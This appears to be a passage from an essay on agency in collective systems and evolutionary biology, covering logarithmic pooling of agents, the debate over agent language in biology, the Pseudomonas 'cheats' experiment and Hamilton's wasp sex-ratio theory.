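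Logarithmic pooling can benefit every member, but only if there are at least three outcomes. With two, the pooled probability lies between the members' own. If one member gives an outcome a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, the pooled probability is 0.79. The second member gains 0.08, but the first loses 0.25. Both lose if they favour opposite outcomes.

Even with three or more outcomes, some agents are incompatible, and no choice of positive weights makes them all better off. A member can also benefit while one of its own parts loses. A region may therefore have reason to oppose an alliance that benefits its country, and a person's desire for sleep may be worse off when the person joins a team.

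Lee and colleagues also show that we can split any agent that gives every outcome some chance into any number of different subagents. For example, an agent with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 is the equal logarithmic pool of one with 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and another with about 0.77, 0.18 and 0.05. Almost any first subagent would work, because we can calculate a second to fit it. Being able to divide an agent this way is therefore no evidence that the parts exist, and Lee and colleagues say their subagents needn't correspond to anything identifiable inside a real system.

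### Predictions are not always preferences

Lee and colleagues treat probabilities as preferences for two reasons, although people can predict things they don't want, as when a doctor gives a patient a 96% chance of dying. The first reason comes from active inference, a theory in which agents act to bring about what they predict. The second is that developers train language models to give high probabilities to the text in their training data, so the logarithm of a probability is close to what training maximises.

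If we treat the probabilities in the example as forecasts, the benefit disappears. The first agent expects its own forecast to score −0.190 and the pooled forecast to score −0.196. Under logarithmic scoring, no agent ever expects a different forecast to score better than its own.

Treating the probabilities as preferences causes another difficulty. If the first agent could choose the outcome, it would do best by making A certain, which would give it a utility of −0.041. Its own probabilities give it only −0.190. Much of the benefit of joining the group comes from making A more likely, which such an agent could have done alone. Lee and colleagues' measure is more plausible for a system that must draw an outcome at random from its probabilities, as a language model often does when it chooses the next word.

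Their most general definition keeps beliefs and preferences separate. In one of their constructions, each member is almost certain of one outcome but wants a different one. With three members, each might give its preferred outcome a probability of only 1%. The pool gives every outcome a probability of one third, so all three are better off. This avoids confusing predictions with preferences, but it still assumes that outcomes will follow the group's probabilities. Pooling wouldn't make the members better off if they couldn't affect the outcome, as with the weather.

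### When the tests disagree

The next table applies the four tests to some of the examples above and to a country with a permanent ruler.

| Collection | Same interests | Consistent choices | Predictable as one agent | Every member benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two friends who always meet at Joe's | Yes | Yes | Not from their shared goal | Yes, compared with not meeting |
| Three drives voting on holidays | No | No | Not with one fixed ranking | Not necessarily |
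| Country using VCG | No | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Country with a random dictator each time | No | No | No | Not necessarily |
| Country with one permanent ruler | No | Yes, if the ruler is consistent | Yes | Not necessarily |

Which test matters depends on what the description is for. A biologist explaining why a bee colony has some trait needs to know about the members' interests, because these affect which alleles spread. Someone forecasting a country's pollution can ignore its citizens' disagreements if a single utility function predicts the result. Benefit to members helps explain why a group stays together, but on its own it is poor evidence that the group is an agent. Bees and flowers benefit each other without making choices together, and an army can act as one agent while sending its soldiers to their deaths.

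The country with a permanent ruler passes the tests of consistency and prediction, but treating the ruler as the agent would explain its behaviour just as well. We can test whether the goal belongs to the country by asking what would happen if someone else took over. If its policies changed to suit the new ruler, the goal was the old ruler's. There would be more reason to attribute a goal to a court that kept following its earlier rulings after all its judges had retired, even when the new judges would have decided those cases differently.

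## Judging whether agent language helps or misleads research

Describing something as an agent can lead a researcher to ask the wrong questions, even when the description is reasonable. Godfrey-Smith thinks this is a danger in evolutionary biology and calls it "Darwinian paranoia". He takes the phrase from Richard Francis, who used it for the habit of explaining every evolutionary outcome "in terms of reasons, plots, and strategies".

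Godfrey-Smith's reason, as Veit reports in *Agential thinking*, is psychological. People are good at thinking about other people, so they find explanations based on goals easy and satisfying. If one goal doesn't fit the facts, they look for another instead of asking whether there is a goal at all. He thinks small, hidden agents are especially tempting, and lists selfish genes and memes alongside demons that possess people and Freud's id and superego. He prefers to describe a population, imagine a new mutation in it and work out what would happen.

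People easily see goals where there are none. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed adults a film of two triangles and a circle moving in and out of a box, and viewers attributed intentions to the shapes. This makes it plausible that talking about goals could mislead biologists, but it doesn't show that biologists who do so reach false conclusions.

### The demand for bad examples

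Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) reviewed Godfrey-Smith's book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* in a collection of the same title, which includes his replies. Dennett found no cases in the book of biologists misled by agent language, so he also looked in Francis's book. He thought most of the examples there presented explanations as rivals when they were compatible, such as a trait's proximate and ultimate causes.

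Dennett also accused Godfrey-Smith of using agent language himself, for example in describing a group as "dealing with" a problem by having one member "prevent" the others from reproducing. Godfrey-Smith accepted "dealing with" as an example but not "prevent", since a closed door can prevent a draught without wanting anything.

More importantly, he conceded that he hadn't compared the results biologists get with and without agent language, which a full answer to his critics would require. He also narrowed his criticism to the practice of treating evolution as a contest between agents that last while organisms come and go. He had no objection to studying adaptations or optimal traits.

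He did offer one theoretical example, from a paper by Jeff Fletcher and Michael Doebeli. In it, some asexual organisms make a useful chemical with allele A, and others make it with allele B of a different gene. Any organism with both alleles dies. A-producers always live beside B-producers, while non-producers live beside each other. If making the chemical leaves an organism with one fewer offspring and gives its neighbour three more, every producer gains two overall and non-producers gain nothing. Both alleles spread, although no carrier of A helps another carrier of A.

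A biologist who thought that A, an allele for helping, could only spread by helping copies of itself would wrongly expect it to disappear. Treating A as an agent that gives up one offspring and gets three back would lead the biologist to expect, correctly, that A does well. Godfrey-Smith objects that this only restates the fact that A does well. Even so, the example counts more against assigning A the goal of helping its copies than against agent language in general.

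### What agent reasoning is for

The biologist David Queller, another of the reviewers, defends agent language because it saves work. He asks whether selection would favour an allele that gives a full sibling one extra offspring but costs a half-sibling three. Weighting each effect by relatedness gives

0.5 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = −0.25,

so the answer is no. A model of allele frequencies would take much longer to build, and a biologist can still build one afterwards to check.

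Queller accepts that this reasoning doesn't account for changes due to chance. He also accepts that it can fail if mutation rates are very high, if migrants keep arriving from a population under different selection, or if the biologist doesn't know how genes produce the trait. In the sickle-cell case, treating a person as the agent doesn't explain why most people lack the best genotype. Queller suggests treating the allele as the agent instead, and its partner allele as part of its environment.

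Gardner points out that science uses many useful fictions. Physicists use perfectly straight lines and objects with no size, and biologists who model rabbit populations allow fractions of a rabbit. He thinks the agent concept is justified in the same way, because it helps biologists notice patterns and derive testable predictions.

He also says that people find some problems of logic much easier when they involve agents with goals. A similar effect occurs in a puzzle about four cards, which show E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that every vowel has an even number on its back. Most people fail to choose the E and the 7. But if the rule is that only adults may drink beer, most people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, and ignore the cola drinker and the 25-year-old.

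Okasha replied that biologists' frequent use of agent language doesn't show that it is useful, since they may use it out of habit. We can at least use Gardner's standard to decide what evidence to look for. If agent language helps, it should lead to correct predictions, and if it misleads, there should be cases where it delayed a discovery. Veit set out to provide such cases.

### The bacteria that stopped making glue

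Veit's main example is an experiment by Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014), described in *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*. They grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in small glass containers of still broth.

The original "smooth" cells live separately. Mutants called "wrinkly spreaders" make too much of a glue that holds cells together after they divide, so they form a mat on the surface, where there is more oxygen. Making the glue slows a cell's growth. Further mutations soon produce smooth cells that benefit from the mat without making glue, and as these multiply, the mat weakens and eventually collapses.

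Biologists call such cells cheats, and many have assumed that groups of cells could evolve into multicellular organisms only by suppressing cheats. Two members of the team, Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr, had suggested in 2010 that mats might instead reproduce through cheats. A smooth cell can leave a doomed mat, and if one of its descendants mutates back to making glue, a new mat can form.

The researchers tested this by requiring mats to reproduce this way. Each line began with a single type of wrinkly cell. After six days, it needed an intact mat that contained smooth cells. The researchers moved only the smooth cells to fresh broth, where they had three days to produce wrinkly cells. The most common wrinkly type then started the next generation.

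In a first trial, all 120 lines were extinct by the sixth generation, mostly because they hadn't produced enough smooth cells in time. For the main experiment, the researchers divided 120 lines into 15 populations of eight. When a line failed, they replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor, usually from the same population. Selection could therefore favour lines that completed the cycle reliably. The experiment ran for ten generations and used 2,400 containers.

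A second set of 120 lines went through the same procedure, except that the researchers discarded the smooth cells and moved only wrinkly ones. They then compared the evolved lines from both treatments with their ancestors. They measured a line's fitness by how many new mats it produced in competition with a marked strain, and cell fitness by how many cells the line's mats contained after six days.

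| | Smooth cells carried forward | Smooth cells discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness of lines | Rose (p = 0.039) | Rose (p < 0.0001) |
| Fitness of cells | Fell (p = 0.003) | Rose (p = 0.036) |
| Production of smooth cells | Earlier and more reliable | Later and less common |

The experiment doesn't support Veit's claim that groups did better when they used cheats than when they purged them, because the lines in the two treatments competed against different marked strains, under different conditions. The important difference is in the second row. When the researchers discarded smooth cells, lines did better because their cells did better, but when they carried smooth cells forward, lines improved even though their mats contained fewer cells.

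The ability to switch between the two types improved. In the fittest line, the switch was a run of seven identical DNA letters in a gene needed to make glue. Adding an eighth letter disabled the gene and made the cell smooth, and removing it made the cell wrinkly again. Another mutation made such changes frequent by raising the cells' mutation rate. When the researchers reversed that mutation, the line switched more slowly and less reliably.

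Hammerschmidt and colleagues conclude that selection had begun to act on the group, with the smooth cells becoming something like its eggs and sperm. This depends on how the smooth cells travel. In a follow-up experiment, Rose, Hammerschmidt and colleagues report in *Meta-population structure and the evolutionary transition to multicellularity* that when cells from different lines competed while travelling, selection favoured fast-growing cells at the expense of the group. Three of the original team also contributed to *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, 2022), whose full title refers to the limits of the "fitness-decoupling metaphor", the idea that a group's fitness can become independent of its cells' fitness.

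### A bad metaphor or the wrong goal?

Veit argues that the word "cheat" made it harder to think of Rainey's hypothesis, because people assume that cheating is bad and that a group must prevent it. The idea seems almost obvious in hindsight, and he wonders why nobody proposed it earlier.

The word "cheat" may have delayed the idea that cheats could serve as the first propagules, but the history doesn't establish that it did. The word didn't stop Rainey and Kerr, who used it in the title of their paper, "Cheats as first propagules". To show that it delayed others, we would need evidence that researchers considered the idea and rejected it because of the word, or that those who used other words thought of it sooner.

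The experiment can even support agent reasoning. Suppose a biologist treats a line of mats as an agent whose goal is to produce more mats. The agent should make smooth cells early and reliably if only they can start the next generation, and make fewer of them if they are always discarded. Both changes occurred. These predictions are easy to make in hindsight, but someone who had asked how a mat could reproduce might have arrived at Rainey's idea.

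The mistake was to assign a goal over too short a time. Smooth cells harm the mat they live in during the six days, but over several generations they can be the only way for the mat's descendants to survive. Calling them cheats describes the harm and leads people to overlook the later benefit.

Veit's other example, from a 2017 review by the biologist Corina Tarnita, is *Myxococcus xanthus*, a bacterium that preys on other microbes. When food runs out, its cells gather into a structure called a fruiting body, where some of them survive as spores. One strain couldn't make viable spores by itself and had to join another strain's fruiting bodies. In laboratory experiments, this strain caused cooperation to break down, but then a mutation that didn't simply repair the original defect produced a new type that no longer needed a partner and became dominant.

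In this case "cheat" was a fair description of the strain at first. Biologists could fail to predict what happened next because their models of cooperation usually include only cooperators and cheats, with no way for a third type to arise, and renaming the two types wouldn't fix that.

Tarnita proposes more neutral terms, such as "producer" and "non-producer". These describe what a cell does and leave open whether it helps or harms the group. They also lose some information, because "non-producer" also covers a smooth cell that floats alone in the broth and takes nothing from a mat. Biologists could use the neutral terms until they have measured a cell's effect on the group, and then report the period over which they measured it. Veit doubts that they will quickly give up words like "cheat", partly because such words in a paper's title may attract more readers.

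### How many sons a wasp should have

To judge agent reasoning fairly, we also have to count its successes. One of the best known is W. D. Hamilton's 1967 explanation of why some insects have far more daughters than sons.

In most species, selection favours having equal numbers of sons and daughters or, more precisely, spending equal resources on them. If males were rarer, the average son would have more offspring than the average daughter, so parents who had more sons would have more grandchildren.

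Hamilton considered species in which a few mothers lay their eggs in the same place and the young mate there before the daughters fly away. A mother's sons then compete with each other for mates. Suppose two wasps each lay 20 eggs, 10 male and 10 female. If all the males are equally likely to mate with each female, each mother's sons father the offspring of 10 females on average. Adding her own 10 daughters gives her 20 routes to grandchildren.

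If one of the mothers instead has 5 sons and 15 daughters, there are 25 young females altogether. Her sons are a third of the males, so they mate with about 8.3 of the females. Adding her 15 daughters gives her 23.3 routes to grandchildren. She does better with fewer sons because she loses few matings and gains five daughters.

If n mothers lay the same number of eggs in one place, the share of sons from which no mother gains by departing is

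(n − 1) / 2n.

Male wasps, like male honeybees, develop from unfertilised eggs. Mating between siblings makes mothers more closely related to their daughters, so the predicted shares of sons are slightly lower.

| Mothers laying together | Sons in the simple model | Sons allowing for wasp genetics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 21% |
| 4 | 38% | 35% |
| 10 | 45% | 44% |

The theory predicts that a mother laying alone will produce just enough sons to mate with all her daughters. In the early 1980s, the biologist John Werren tested this on *Nasonia vitripennis*, a wasp that lays its eggs on fly pupae. When a mother laid alone, about a tenth of her offspring were sons, and the share rose towards a half as more mothers laid together.

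As with the mouse and the cheese, the evidence is good because the animals' behaviour changed with their circumstances as the supposed goal predicts. Researchers also need to check that crowding doesn't kill more female larvae than male ones, since that would raise the share of sons without a change in the mothers' behaviour.

A biologist could derive the same formula without agent language, by tracking the frequencies of alleles that affect the share of sons. But it is much quicker to ask what a mother should do if she wants as many grandchildren as possible.

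One successful prediction doesn't settle the dispute between Gardner and Godfrey-Smith, and one failure wouldn't either. The comparison Godfrey-Smith described would have to include many predictions, chosen without knowing how they turned out.

### Whether agency explains anything more

Hamilton's reasoning only requires wasps to behave as if they had a goal. The other of Okasha's two motivations for using agent language is the belief that organisms really are agents. People who believe this sometimes go further and claim that agency explains things that genes, mechanisms and selection cannot.

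The biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh defended an agency perspective in 2022. They argued that gene-centred research leaves gaps in our understanding of how traits develop, how offspring inherit them and where new ones come from. They define agency as a living system's capacity to take part in its own development and upkeep by adjusting to its conditions.

For example, if a gardener takes two cuttings from a plant and grows one in the sun and one in the shade, the shaded one will often grow larger, thinner leaves, which catch more of the available light. The cuttings have the same genes, so a list of their genes can't explain the difference. On the agency view, we have to explain it by how the whole plant responds to the shade to stay alive.

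In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) argue that this view is theoretically unsound and that there is no evidence it could advance experimental research. In their view, complex feedback mechanisms that evolved by natural selection explain the same phenomena better. For the cuttings, biologists can study how light affects the plant's hormones and growth, and explain the mechanism's evolution by the advantage it gave the plant's ancestors.

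If a supporter of the agency view replies that "agency" means this feedback, then mechanisms and selection can explain agency. A better reply would be to point to organisms that cope with conditions their ancestors never faced. In 1942, the Dutch anatomist E. J. Slijper described a goat that was born without usable front legs and learned to walk on its hind legs. Its bones and muscles developed unusual shapes that suited this way of moving. Selection can't have favoured goats for walking on two legs, because goats don't normally do it.

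Selection could still have favoured bones and muscles that grow according to the loads on them, and such growth would produce much the same result in a two-legged goat. To show that agency adds something, its supporters would have to predict an animal's adjustment to a new injury better than someone who knew only how its tissues respond to use. Until they do, DiFrisco and Gawne have the stronger case. Their objection doesn't count against Hamilton's use of agent reasoning, which doesn't claim to replace mechanisms or selection and has produced a successful research programme.

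### When to stop using the description

Agent language may have stopped helping if researchers change the agent's goal after every surprising result. A wasp that lays alone has more sons than she needs, and a biologist might say that the extra sons are insurance in case some die. This is a reasonable suggestion if the biologist then tests whether wasps have more sons where sons are more likely to die. Without such a test, the biologist could explain away the next surprise just as easily by adding another goal.

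Another bad sign is a word such as "cheat" or "selfish" replacing a measurement. A researcher can check for this by swapping the word for a plain description of the behaviour and seeing whether the conclusion still follows. For example, "the group must suppress its cheats" sounds obviously true, but replacing "cheats" with "cells that make no glue" shows that the claim needs evidence.

Sometimes, as with Dennett's lectern, describing something as an agent doesn't change what anyone would predict about it. The description may still be a convenient summary for a lecture.

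The most serious sign that agent language is misleading research is that nobody has considered an explanation without an agent. Suppose a storm carries six lizards to an island, and five happen to have blue tails. If most lizards there have blue tails a century later, a biologist who asks what the tails are for may think of several plausible answers, all of them wrong if blue is common only because most of the first lizards had it. Comparing the island with others that lizards reached separately would help, since chance should produce different colours on different islands, while a real advantage should tend to produce the same one.
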